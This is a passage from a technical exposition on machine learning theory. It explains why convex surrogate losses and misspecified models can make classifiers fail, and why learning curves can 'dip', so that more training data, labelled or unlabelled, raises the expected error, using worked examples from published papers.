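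Long and Servedio describe a choice between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses. They add that an unrestricted score could avoid this choice by classifying every example with the same low confidence. With 10% noise, the ideal logistic score is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 at every example. A linear score without a constant term can classify all three positions correctly, but it can't equal 2.2 at all of them.

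Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, object that nearly all of the papers citing Long and Servedio's result attribute the failure to convex losses or boosting and leave out the restriction to linear classifiers. To test this, they designed a boosting algorithm that can build several kinds of model with the same type of loss. It can fail just as badly on Long and Servedio's data when it builds linear separators, but it learns the Bayes classifier at any noise level when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers. They also think that blaming only the model class would go too far, because the failure takes a combination of algorithm, loss and model. That seems right, since the linear class contains a good classifier for these data, and a method that minimised the error rate directly would find it.

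Regularisation doesn't remove the problem either. Long and Servedio proved that boosting can fail in a similar way even when it stops early or limits the sum of the absolute weights.

Their theorem does not rule out every convex loss for every kind of noise. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) points to a convex loss that works for large-margin half-spaces when all labels have the same flip probability. It also proves that convex losses fail, even with a margin, under Massart noise, where the flip probability can differ from object to object up to a fixed limit. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) gives further examples in which linear methods cannot reach the best classifier when trained on single noisy labels, but can when trained on combined labels from several annotators.

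### What happens when the data are perfectly separable

If noise and stray points cause the trouble, convex losses should at least succeed when some linear classifier makes no mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues, citing Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, state that a convex loss has a worst-case error of zero on such separable data if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there.

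The eleven points are a counterexample to the claim. Squared loss is convex and differentiable, and its derivative at zero is −2. A threshold at 0 separates the points perfectly, but the classifier that minimizes squared loss gets one of them wrong. The requirement that inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin makes no difference, because dividing all positions by 100 multiplies the least-squares slope by 100 and leaves every prediction unchanged. The example with 99 nearby points and one distant one shows that the error can be close to one half.

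The mistake seems to come from applying a theorem about all functions to linear ones. Among all functions, the one that minimizes squared loss gives the average label at each point. For separable data, that function is a step from −1 to +1, which no straight line can match.

A weaker version of the claim is true. Suppose that φ never increases, has a negative slope at zero, and has a greatest lower bound L. Every misclassified point then has a loss of at least φ(0), and every other point has a loss of at least L, so

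error rate ≤ (Rφ(f) − L) / (φ(0) − L).

On separable data, multiplying a perfect classifier's weights by a huge number makes all the margins huge, and the expected loss approaches L, its lowest possible value. Any method that drives the loss toward L therefore also drives the error rate to zero. This holds for the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. The logistic loss has no surrogate optimum in this case because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss a little further, as Long and Servedio (2021) point out in *The perils of being unhinged*.

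The lower bound L is necessary. The same note examines the "unhinged" loss, φ(m) = 1 − m, which other researchers had proposed because random label noise does not affect its optimum. If the length of the weight vector is limited, the optimal weights point in the direction of the average of y·x, and flipping labels at random shortens this average without changing its direction. But a point far on the correct side lowers this loss as much as a point equally far on the wrong side raises it. Long and Servedio give a separable distribution on three points in the plane where the classifier that minimises this loss gets half of the data wrong, even without noise.

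### Less hostile data

All of these results concern worst cases, and the researchers chose the distributions to make the surrogate fail. The results show that no convex loss has a general guarantee, but they don't show how large the gap is for data that someone might collect. Several papers have tried to find results for better-behaved distributions.

The fitted classifier can differ from the one with fewest errors even without distant outliers. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) notes that earlier counterexamples relied on the hinge loss being sensitive to distant errors, and proves that hinge minimisation keeps a fixed excess error under much more benign conditions. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) proves that even when the inputs are Gaussian, no convex surrogate can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the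 best classifier's error.

But the gap becomes much smaller when the data are spread out in every direction, with light tails and no extreme concentrations. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) studied logistic regression on such distributions. Earlier work had shown that it reaches an error of roughly √OPT, where OPT is the best error rate of a linear classifier through the origin. Ji and colleagues constructed a distribution in the plane where its error is at least of that order. Most of the data lie evenly in a disc, with correct labels. A small share, OPT, sits off to one side with wrong labels. Together with a skewed strip of correctly labelled data, it tilts the fitted boundary by an angle of order √OPT, so the classifier mislabels the wedge between the fitted boundary and the best one.

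Their lower bound is √OPT/(60π), which exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%. The theorem therefore describes how the gap scales for very clean data, and does not predict a visible loss at ordinary error rates. The bound also uses a distribution whose density has sharp edges. When the density changes smoothly with direction, they proved that logistic regression comes within a constant factor of OPT for bounded data, and within an extra logarithmic factor for unbounded data with light tails.

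In *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, Talwar (2020) looks for conditions that would explain why support vector machines and logistic regression are surprisingly robust to bad training labels in practice. He splits the training data into clean points and a fraction η of outliers.

- Some linear classifier separates the clean points with a gap of γ on each side.
- Clean points are not isolated. For any direction, most of them lie in a thin slice perpendicular to it (a "dense pancake") that contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean points. The slice extends τ to either side, with τ at most γ/2.
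- The outliers do not pull too hard in any one direction. Talwar measures this by adding up the vectors y·x over a subset of the outliers and taking the length of the sum, for whichever subset makes it longest.

For the hinge loss on n points, with a suitable limit on the length of the weights, the fitted classifier gets nearly all clean points right if

(1 − η) ρ √(γ² − τ²) n > (longest sum over the outliers).

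The proof uses the same balance of forces as before. Suppose the fitted classifier gets a clean point wrong. The other clean points in its slice then also have low margins, so all of them pull the weights back toward the good classifier. At the optimum, the outliers must cancel this pull, since nothing else can. If their total pull is too weak, the fitted classifier cannot get the clean point wrong.

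For the four-group problem, the condition gives the exact point where the failure begins. All the inner points have y·x = M, so they share one slice with ρ = 1 and τ = 0. The outer points add up to vn. The condition becomes (1 − v)M > v, and every convex loss with a negative slope at zero fails when (1 − v)M < v.

Outliers that can lie anywhere are dangerous in any number of dimensions, and Talwar can only guarantee robustness to a fraction of them proportional to γρ. An adversary who can change labels but not positions is much less dangerous. In d dimensions, points from a well-spread distribution lie in many different directions, so their pulls mostly cancel, which cannot happen in the one-dimensional counterexamples. The sum of m such points has length about m/√d, whereas m aligned points would give m. If the gap is a large enough multiple of 1/√d and the distribution meets a few further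 conditions, an adversary can flip a constant fraction of the labels with almost no effect on the classifier.

This is less clearly reassuring about dipping, because Talwar considers corrupted labels and measures success only on the clean data. He sets aside the case in which the true distribution is not linearly separable, where the aim should be a low error rate on all the data. In the three-lobe problem no label is wrong. The lobe that a linear classifier has to sacrifice is a quarter of the real data, and its objects all pull the boundary in the same direction. If each hump is treated as a single point, the boundary is at 0.5, and the sacrificed lobe counts as outliers, then three quarters of the objects are 0.5 away on the correct side and one quarter are 1.5 away on the wrong side. Multiplying each fraction by its distance gives 0.375 for both sides. Talwar's condition requires the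 correct side's product to be larger, so it narrowly fails.

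## Why a small sample can beat an infinite one

The gap between the surrogate optimum and the best-in-class classifier determines only where a learning curve ends. For the curve to dip, classifiers trained on less data must also make fewer errors on average. Viering and Loog illustrate how this can happen with a lucky sample of two examples from a version of the three-lobe problem. But lucky samples occur in almost every problem, and they produce a dip only if they are common enough to pull the average error below its infinite-data limit.

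### One far point in a hundred

Here is a made-up problem that can be worked out exactly. Half of the objects lie on each side of zero. Most of them are at a distance of 1, and one in a hundred is at a distance of 51. The classifier is linear without a constant term, so it predicts the sign of wx, and whether it is right depends only on the sign of w and the product xy:

| xy | Probability | Kind of object |
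|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.69 | near zero, label matches its side |
| −1 | 0.30 | near zero, label opposite to its side |
| −51 | 0.01 | far from zero, label opposite to its side |

A positive w classifies the first kind correctly and the other two incorrectly, for an error rate of 0.31. A negative w has an error rate of 0.69.

For every convex loss with a negative slope at zero, the fitted w has the same sign as the sum of xᵢyᵢ over the training set, by the same argument as in the four-group problem. The average of xy is 0.69 − 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.12, so training on unlimited data gives a negative w and an error rate of 0.69, the worst in the model class.

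For odd n the sum can't be zero, because every value of xy is odd. The expected error is then

R̄(n) = 0.69 − 0.38 · P(sum > 0).

In a sample of n examples, where n is at most 51, one far point outweighs all the others together. The sum is positive only if the sample has no far point and most of the near points have the label that matches their side. The probability of having no far point is 0.99ⁿ.

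| n | No far point in the sample | Majority of near points right, if there is no far point | Fitted w positive | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.697 | 0.690 | 0.428 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.389 |
| 11 | 0.895 | 0.918 | 0.822 | 0.378 |
| 21 | 0.810 | 0.972 | 0.787 | 0.391 |
| 51 | 0.599 | 0.998 | 0.598 | 0.463 |
| 101 | 0.362 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.538 |

Each near example is like a vote that is right 70% of the time, and a majority of many such votes is more reliable than one. Going from 1 to 11 examples raises the chance of a correct majority by 22 percentage points, while the chance of a sample without a far point drops by less than 10 points. Beyond 11 examples, the majority can become only a little more reliable, but each further example is another chance to draw a far point. With 37 or more examples, the expected error is higher than with a single example.

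The expected error rises unevenly. In the last row, "fitted w positive" is higher than "no far point" because 100 near points occasionally outweigh a far one. Outweighing it takes a surplus of more than 51 correct votes, which requires about 130 near points on average. The expected error therefore drops back to about 0.51 at 151 examples, then climbs again to 0.54 at 201 and 0.60 at 1,001. At 10,001 it is within half a percentage point of 0.69.

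The initial fall depends on having noise to average out. In the four-group problem of Ben-David and colleagues, with v = 0.1 and M = 0.05, xy is +0.05 for 90% of points and −1 for the rest. The inner points never disagree with each other, so a second one adds nothing to the first, and one outer point outweighs up to 19 of them. For the same learner and up to 20 examples, the expected error is

R̄(n) = 0.9 − 0.8 · 0.9ⁿ,

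which is 0.18 with one example, 0.43 with five and 0.80 with twenty.

### How the curve approaches its limit

In both problems, the learner can choose between only two classifiers. Most methods can adjust their decision boundary by small amounts, and for these a Taylor expansion shows whether the error falls or rises toward its limit as the training set grows.

Let t be the vector of parameters that fixes the boundary, t* its value at the surrogate optimum, and t̂ the estimate from n training examples. If the error rate is smooth near t*, then

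R01(t̂) ≈ R01(t*) + g·(t̂ − t*) + ½ (t̂ − t*)ᵀ H (t̂ − t*),

where g is the gradient of the error rate at t* and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives there. Now average over training sets. For standard estimators on well-behaved data, the average of t̂ − t* is about b/n for some vector b, the bias coefficient, and the covariance matrix of t̂ is about Σ/n. This gives

R̄(n) = R01(t*) + (1/n) [ g·b + ½ tr(HΣ) ] + smaller terms,

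where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single parameter, the second term in the bracket is half the second derivative times the variance coefficient.

If the bracket is negative, the expected error is below its limit for every large enough n. The error is therefore lowest at a finite sample size, so the classifier dips.

Expansions of this kind are older than the name "dipping". Schervish (1981), in *Asymptotic Expansions for the Means and Variances of Error Rates*, expanded expected error rates in the inverses of the sample sizes for normally distributed classes. Fukunaga and Hayes (1988), in *Statistical Classifier Design and Evaluation*, derived the half-trace term for any smooth function of unbiased estimates and applied it to linear and quadratic discriminants. They also used the 1/n law to extrapolate error rates to unlimited data. Their quadratic classifiers,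 trained on radar readings of a Camaro and a Dodge van with 66 measurements per reading, had an error rate of 25.4% with 360 readings per class and 21.4% with 720. A straight line in 1/n through these two results predicts 17.4% for unlimited data, and a classifier trained on 4,400 readings had an error rate of 17.2%. The bracket was evidently positive for these data. If it were negative, the 1/n law would predict that the error rate rises with more data.

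The bias coefficient is nonzero for many surrogate losses, even with a single weight. Write ψ for the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the weight, ψ′ and ψ″ for the next two derivatives, and A for the average of ψ′, all at t*. Then

b = Cov(ψ, ψ′)/A² − E[ψ″] Var(ψ)/(2A³).

*The Bias of Estimating Equations* (O'Neill, 1994) gives an expression for several parameters at once and uses it to find the error rate of logistic regression in two examples where the model is wrong. *The bias of Fisher's linear discriminant function* (O'Neill, 1992) expands the mean of Fisher's rule when the two classes have different covariance matrices. *Error rates of non-bayes classification rules* (O'Neill, 1992) is the most relevant to dipping. It expands the expected error of rules that do not converge to the Bayes classifier, and finds Fisher's discriminant quite robust to unequal covariances,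 so a wrong model need not raise the error much.

### Why the bracket needs a gap

Suppose that t* is a local minimum of the error rate and is not on the edge of the allowed range. Then the gradient g is zero, so the bias term vanishes. The error rate does not curve downward in any direction, so H has no negative eigenvalues. The trace of HΣ is a sum of these non-negative curvatures, each multiplied by the variance of the estimate in that direction, so the bracket cannot be negative. Fukunaga and Hayes prove a related result for the case where t* gives the Bayes classifier, in which estimation from a finite sample can only add errors.

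The argument is shorter and needs no derivatives if t* has the lowest error rate in the model class. No training set can then produce a classifier with a lower error rate, so the average error rate over training sets can't be lower either.

The bracket can therefore be negative only if some classifier near the surrogate optimum has a lower error rate than the optimum itself. In addition, either the small-sample bias must push the boundary toward fewer errors, which makes g·b negative, or the error rate must curve downward at t* in directions where the estimate varies.

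### The same gap with and without a dip

The nearest mean classifier isolates the effect of curvature. Suppose the negative class is a Gaussian centered at 0 and the positive class is an equal mixture of Gaussians centered at 1 and D. Each Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two classes are equally common. With k training examples from each class, the boundary lies halfway between the two sample means. Its expected position is the same for every k, so its bias coefficient is zero.

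With D = 5, the average of the positive class is 3, and unlimited data put the boundary at 1.5. It cuts off most of the lobe at 1, for an error rate of 0.211. The best threshold, at 0.67, has an error rate of 0.109. The second derivative of the error rate at 1.5 is −0.215 and the variance of the boundary is 1.125/k, so

expected error ≈ 0.211 − 0.121/k.

With D = 2.5, the boundary tends to 0.875 and the error rate to 0.120, which is still worse than the best threshold's 0.109. But the second derivative is now +0.405 and the variance is 0.266/k, so

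expected error ≈ 0.120 + 0.054/k.

The table compares these approximations with a full calculation, which includes small samples where the two averages come out in the wrong order and reverse the predictions.

| Examples per class | D = 5, full | D = 5, expansion | D = 2.5, full | D = 2.5, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.195 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.147 |
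| 4 | 0.197 | 0.181 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.199 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 40 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| unlimited | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

With the far lobe at 5, the error falls until there are four examples per class and then rises. With the lobe at 2.5, it keeps falling. Loog and Viering call two conditions essential for dipping: a misspecified model class and a training objective that differs from the evaluation measure. Both problems meet these conditions, but only the first dips, so the conditions are not sufficient, though they may be necessary.

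The difference comes from which objects lie close to the limiting boundary. From one training set to the next, the boundary varies around 1.5, moving left about as often as right. A shift to the left corrects the classification of positive objects just below 1.5, while a shift to the right misclassifies positive objects just above it. Hardly any negative objects lie that far out. The lobe at 1 thins out to the right, so shifts to the left correct more objects than shifts to the right misclassify, and the variation lowers the average error. Around 0.875, the surplus of positive over negative objects is still growing from left to right, so the variation raises the average error.

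With more data, the trained classifier varies less from sample to sample, which increases the error in the first problem and reduces it in the second. The bracketed term changes sign when the far lobe is at about 3.7.

### Where unstable predictions help

The same reasoning works at a single point x, without any reference to a boundary's shape. In 1997 it was part of an explanation of why crude classifiers often do well. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, considers methods that estimate f, the probability of a positive label at x, and predict positive if the estimate exceeds ½. The estimate varies with the training set. Friedman approximates its distribution by a normal one with mean m and standard deviation σ. For f above ½, the method then disagrees with the Bayes classifier with probability Φ(−(m − ½)/σ), and

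error at x = (1 − f) + (2f − 1) · Φ(−(m − ½)/σ).

The errors below are for f = 0.8. The first column is for a method whose average estimate is 0.55, and the second is for one whose average estimate is 0.45.

| σ | Error with m = 0.55 | Error with m = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Averages of 0.45 and 0.55 are both far from 0.8, but 0.55 is on the correct side of ½, so reducing the estimate's variance makes it classify correctly more often. An estimate that averages 0.45 classifies correctly only when it exceeds ½, which happens less often as its variance falls. Friedman calls the signed distance from ½ the "boundary bias" and counts it as positive when the average is on the wrong side.

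Friedman notes that, for a given bias, variance generally decreases as the sample grows. More data therefore raise the error where the boundary bias stays positive.

In some methods the bias shrinks as well. Friedman simulated a nearest-neighbour problem with 20 measurements, only one of which mattered, and with three quarters of the objects in one class. Averaging over neighbours pulled the estimates toward ¾, so in much of the region that belonged to the rarer class the average was on the wrong side of ½. Even with the best number of neighbours at each sample size, between 5 and 9, the error fell only from 19.5% with 100 examples to 10.5% with 12,800. Giving the rarer class three times the weight moved the averages back to the right side and cut the error at 12,800 examples to 1.6%. Positive boundary bias slowed learning here but did not reverse it, because a larger sample brings the neighbours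 closer to x, which reduces the bias. A misspecified linear model lacks this protection because its bias does not vanish with more data.

Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, reaches a similar result without the normal approximation. The "main prediction" at x is the label that the method predicts most often over all training sets of a given size. The bias B(x) is 1 if the main prediction differs from the Bayes classifier's and 0 otherwise. The variance V(x) is the fraction of training sets whose prediction differs from the main one. With two classes and no label noise,

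expected error at x = B(x) + (1 − 2B(x)) V(x).

With two classes, the expected error at x is V(x) if the point is unbiased and 1 − V(x) if it is biased, so variance adds errors at unbiased points and removes them at biased ones. With more than two classes, variance removes fewer errors at biased points, because a prediction that differs from the wrong main prediction may also be wrong.

Researchers disagree about how to define bias and variance. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* criticises an earlier scheme in which the variance could be negative. Domingos replies that the variance stays positive but is subtracted at biased points. *On Bias Plus Variance* offers a correction term to help explain Friedman's counterintuitive result. The choice of definition doesn't change the expected error, so it matters little for dipping.

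Domingos also measured these quantities on 30 standard datasets, using 100 resampled training sets for each. For decision trees, the variance at biased points typically offset a large part of the variance at unbiased points. Helpful instability is therefore common in real data, although harmful instability was usually larger. Domingos kept the training set size fixed and assumed noise-free labels, so the experiment is not direct evidence of dipping. For nearest neighbours, going from 1 to 21 neighbours lowered the variance by only 0.8 percentage points on average, while the bias rose by 4.9. This contradicts Friedman's suggestion that very large numbers of neighbours should help. Domingos thinks the boundary bias may turn positive for most examples as the neighbourhoods grow.

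Under these definitions, the error in the problem with one far point in a hundred rises for two different reasons. Up to about 69 examples, most training sets give a positive w, so the main prediction for the near objects is right. The error rises between 11 and 69 examples because more and more training sets contain a far point, which makes the predictions less stable. Beyond that, the main prediction is wrong, and the error rises, with some interruptions, because a growing share of training sets give the wrong prediction. Friedman's account of shrinking variance covers only this later stage.

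### What the expansion leaves out

The 1/n expansion fails on the far-point problem. The error rate is a step function of w and is flat at 0.69 around the surrogate optimum. Its gradient and second derivative are therefore zero there, which makes the bracket zero even though the dip is 31 percentage points deep. The share of training sets that give the right sign eventually shrinks exponentially, faster than any power of 1/n, but it starts high and is still about 24% with 1,001 examples.

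The expansion also requires the error rate to be smooth at the surrogate optimum. In the symmetric three-lobe problem, the surrogate optimum for squared or logistic loss is a score of zero everywhere. An arbitrarily small change in the weights can then put the boundary anywhere on the line, so the error rate has no derivatives at that optimum. The nearest mean classifier has a similar problem when the two true class averages coincide, because the slightest difference between the sample averages decides which side gets which label. That is why its advantage over guessing shrank like 1/√k in the earlier calculation, much more slowly than 1/k.

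The expansion is also unreliable for very small samples, because the terms it neglects can be larger than the ones it keeps. In the table for D = 5, the expansion predicts an error of 0.090 with one example per class, which is lower than any threshold can achieve. Fukunaga and Hayes found a similar failure for quadratic discriminants with 64 measurements. With 192 examples per class, their formula predicted an error rate of 48.9%, but the average in their simulations was 31.3%. With 3,200 per class, the prediction was 12.3% and the simulated average was 12.2%.

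Finally, a curve can dip even when the bracket is positive. One example is the lopsided version of the three-lobe problem, with 60% of class B in one lobe and 40% in the other. If all the training examples again lie at the centres of their humps, the nearest mean boundary tends to 0.9, where the second derivative of the error rate is about +1.19. The boundary's variance is 0.24/k for k examples of class B, so the bracket is about +0.14 and the curve must eventually approach its limit of 0.372 from above. But the expected error starts far below that limit, at 0.257 with one B example, and rises to 0.376 with ten and 0.381 with twenty before slowly declining. Measurements that began at 50 examples would show the error falling with every increase in the sample, but it would always stay above the 0.257 expected with a single example of class B.

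## Classifiers built on a wrong probability model

Many classifiers fit a probability model to the training data, then give each object the label that is most probable under the fitted model. Discriminant analysis works this way, and so does naive Bayes, which treats the measurements as independent within each class.

For a model g of the measurements and the label together, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that maximum likelihood minimises in the limit has two parts, because log g(x, y) = log g(y | x) + log g(x):

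D(p‖g) = E[log p(y | x) − log g(y | x)] + E[log p(x) − log g(x)].

The first part measures how well the model describes the probability of each label given the measurements, which is all a classifier needs. The second part measures how well it describes the measurements themselves. A misspecified family often can't make both parts small, and the model with the smallest total may have a large first part. For instance, the Gaussian closest to a given distribution is the one with the same mean and covariance, regardless of where that puts the decision boundary. This is why quadratic discriminant analysis dips on Loog and Duin's modified problem.

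### A choice between two probabilities

Likelihood can also lead to the wrong classifier when the learner ignores the measurements. Loog and Viering cite a textbook lemma as a very simple case of dipping, in which the learner only estimates the proportion of positive objects, choosing between 0.45 and 0.95. If it chooses 0.45, it labels every object negative, and if it chooses 0.95, it labels every object positive. The true proportion is 5/9, so the error rate is 0.556 with the first value and 0.444 with the second.

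With unlimited data, maximum likelihood chooses 0.45, because its divergence from the true share of 5/9 is 0.022 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.673 for 0.95. The value 0.95 is on the correct side of one half but is far too high. Each negative example is eleven times as probable under 0.45 as under 0.95, while each positive example is only about twice as probable under 0.95 as under 0.45. The learner therefore chooses 0.95 only if more than 76% of its training examples are positive.

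Small samples are often that lopsided, so the learning curve can be worked out from the binomial distribution:

| Training examples | Probability of choosing 0.95 | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.537 |
| 5 | 0.265 | 0.526 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.544 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 0.553 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.556 |

The error is lowest with a single training example and is above one half with unlimited data, which is worse than random guessing. This result depends on the unusual set of values the learner can choose from. A learner that could choose any probability would converge to 5/9 and label everything positive. Replacing 0.95 with 0.65 would have the same effect on the labels, because 0.65 is closer to 5/9 in divergence than 0.45 is.

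### Adding examples without labels

Unlabelled objects are often much easier to obtain than labelled ones. A joint model of the measurements and the label can learn from both, because it also gives an unlabelled object a probability, which is the sum of the object's joint probabilities with each of the two classes. Semi-supervised learning of this kind maximises the combined likelihood of the labelled and unlabelled examples.

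Cozman and Cohen (2006), in *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning*, worked out where this leads. If a share λ of the examples have labels, the fitted parameters θ tend to the values that maximise

λ E[log g(x, y | θ)] + (1 − λ) E[log g(x | θ)].

When the family contains the true distribution, the same θ maximises both terms, so the proportion of labelled data does not affect the limit. Labelled and unlabelled data generally lead to different limits if the family is misspecified. A learner with many labelled examples then starts near the labelled-data limit. As it receives more unlabelled examples, λ shrinks and the fit moves toward the unlabelled-data limit. If the error rate is higher there, enough unlabelled data must eventually raise the error.

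In their made-up example, a classifier predicts a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less or more than 15 pounds. Half of the babies are boys. Among mothers of girls, 80% had no craving, compared with 10% among mothers of boys. Weight gain depends only on the craving. Of the mothers without a craving, 70% gained less than 15 pounds, compared with 20% of those with one. The best rule predicts a girl if the mother had no craving and a boy otherwise, with an error rate of 15%.

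Naive Bayes wrongly treats craving and weight gain as independent within each sex. Cozman and Cohen give it the true craving rates, so it only has to estimate the share of boys and how weight gain depends on sex. The table lists the probability of a girl in each case.

| Craving | Weight gain | Share of mothers | True probability | Labelled limit | Unlabelled limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Less | 31.5% | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
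| No | More | 13.5% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Yes | Less | 11% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Yes | More | 44% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

With labels, the probabilities are inaccurate, but each is on the correct side of one half, so the error rate is still 15%. Without labels, the probability in the third row moves to the wrong side, and the error rate rises to 22%.

The cause is the association between craving and weight gain. In naive Bayes, this association can come only from the difference between the sexes, so the fit exaggerates that difference. Of the mothers of girls, 60% gained less than 15 pounds, as did 25% of the mothers of boys, but the estimates in the unlabelled limit are 78% and 7%. With these estimates, the wrong model exactly reproduces the frequencies of all four combinations of craving and weight gain, so no test on any amount of unlabelled data could reveal that the model is wrong.

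By the formula above, the damage starts in large samples when λ falls below about 22% (roughly three and a half unlabelled examples for each labelled one), because the third row then crosses one half. Labelled data alone can't produce a dip here, because they lead to the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve.

In a second example, each object has two measurements, and both classes are Gaussian with variances of 1. The negative class makes up 60% of objects and is centred at (0, 1.5), while the positive class is centred at (1.5, 0). The learner is given the Gaussian form, centres and variances, and estimates only the share of each class. However, it wrongly treats the two measurements as uncorrelated in the positive class, where their true correlation is ρ. Its boundary is the line x₂ = x₁ + γ, where the estimated class shares determine γ.

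| True correlation ρ | Best γ | γ from labelled data | γ from unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.458 | −0.270 | −0.120 |
| −0.8 | −0.372 | −0.270 | −0.345 |
| −0.2 | −0.290 | −0.270 | −0.294 |

For ρ = 0.8, the error rate is 7.0% with the best line of this form, 7.4% with unlimited labelled data and 8.1% with unlimited unlabelled data. Applying the 1/n expansion to the labelled curve gives a bracket of about +0.16, so further labelled examples lower the expected error, while a large number of unlabelled ones raises it. For ρ = −0.8, the unlabelled data help, although the model is just as wrong. For ρ = −0.2, the best line lies between the two limits, and a mix with about 8% labelled examples reaches it. A wrong model is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of harm. The harm depends on which of the two limits has the higher error rate, and nobody can determine that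 from the unlabelled data.

Cozman and Cohen also ran naive Bayes on simulated data with 30, 300 or 3,000 labelled examples and up to about 10,000 unlabelled ones. When the data satisfied the independence assumption, unlabelled examples reduced the error. When each measurement also depended on one other measurement, the error grew with the number of unlabelled examples. With 49 measurements, unlabelled examples helped when labelled examples were scarce but hurt when they were plentiful. The results followed the same pattern on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of real records. Estimates from 30 labelled examples vary so much from sample to sample that steadier estimates are worth having even if they are slightly biased.

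Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, suggest using unlabelled data to check modelling assumptions. If adding the data raises the error, the assumptions are probably wrong and need changing. They add that a few hundred well-chosen labelled examples may be more useful than thousands of unlabelled ones.

They also state that unlabelled data always help when the model is correct, which is true of maximum likelihood in large samples but not of every method at every sample size. In *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning*, Krijthe and Loog (2016) trained a least-squares classifier on two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions, where the ideal boundary is linear. The classifier had ten labelled examples per class and used unlabelled examples only to improve its estimate of the covariance. As unlabelled examples were added, the error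 rose more steeply than it did with additional labelled examples, then fell more slowly. This is peaking, which comes from estimating a covariance matrix with too few examples. On most of the eight benchmark datasets Krijthe and Loog tried, the error seemed unlikely ever to fall below that of the classifier trained on the labelled examples alone.

Dipping makes such results less surprising. If even labelled examples can permanently raise the expected error, there is little reason to expect a general guarantee for unlabelled examples, which lack the most useful part. Safe methods are still possible, since a method can always ignore the unlabelled data, but a method that puts every example into one likelihood does not have this protection.

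### Bayesian classifiers that stay suboptimal

Maximum likelihood selects a single model, while a Bayesian method weights many models by how well they explain the data. Grünwald and Langford (2004) proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that the Bayesian method can also fail when the models are wrong, no matter how much data it has.

The learner starts with a list of classifiers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, and a prior probability for each. Applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of the observed labels under each classifier. The usual way to get this probability is to assume that the best classifier is wrong with the same probability θ on every object. The learner can then average the predictions of all the classifiers, weighted by their posterior probabilities, or use the single most probable classifier.

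The minimum description length principle (MDL) leads to nearly the same choice by a different route. It selects the classifier that allows the shortest description of the training labels. The length is the number of bits needed to name the classifier, log₂(1/P(c)), plus the number needed to specify which labels it gets wrong. For a classifier that is wrong on a fraction μ of n examples, the second number is about n·H(μ), where

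H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ).

In the construction, each object has an infinite list of binary measurements, one for each classifier, and each classifier reports its own measurement as the label. The first classifier, c₀, is wrong, say, 20% of the time. The other classifiers are all correct on 40% of objects, the easy ones. On the other 60%, the hard ones, each of them is right or wrong by an independent coin flip, so each is wrong 30% of the time overall.

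In a training set of 1,000 examples, suppose about 600 are hard. A given bad classifier labels all 600 correctly with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, but there are infinitely many bad classifiers, so one numbered around 2⁶⁰⁰ will make no mistakes on the training set. The prior falls off slowly, roughly like 1/k for the k-th classifier, so naming this one takes about 600 bits. Naming c₀ takes only a few bits, but specifying its 200 or so mistakes takes about 722. The bad classifier is therefore chosen because its total description is shorter, even though it will be wrong on 30% of new objects.

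More data do not help, because both code lengths grow in proportion to n. With 10,000 examples they are about 6,000 and 7,220 bits, and a different lucky classifier wins by a larger margin. In general, the failure occurs whenever twice the error rate of the bad classifiers is less than H(μ), where μ is the error rate of the good one. The gap between the two error rates can be widest at μ = 20%, where the bad classifiers can have an error rate of almost 36.1%.

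The theorem describes the error rate in the limit, and Grünwald and Langford do not discuss the shape of the learning curve. The curve does dip if c₀ has the highest prior probability, which is consistent with the theorem's assumptions. With one training example, the label takes the same number of bits to encode in MDL's second step under every classifier, so MDL chooses c₀ and has an error rate of 20%, the lowest in the class. In the limit, MDL's error rate is 30%. Choosing the most probable classifier gives the same result with a uniform prior on θ. If a bad classifier has the highest prior probability instead, the error can also start high, and the theorem then shows only that the error is high in the limit.

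This dip has a different cause from the earlier ones. Grünwald and Langford prove that the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence is c₀ with θ = 20%, so the surrogate optimum is also the best classifier in the class. The learner never converges to it because, at every sample size, the list contains classifiers whose training error is far below their true error. The average training loss therefore does not approach the expected loss uniformly across the class. This cannot happen with a class of limited flexibility, such as linear classifiers in a fixed number of dimensions. Grünwald and Langford note that this Bayesian method does converge to the best classifier in such classes.

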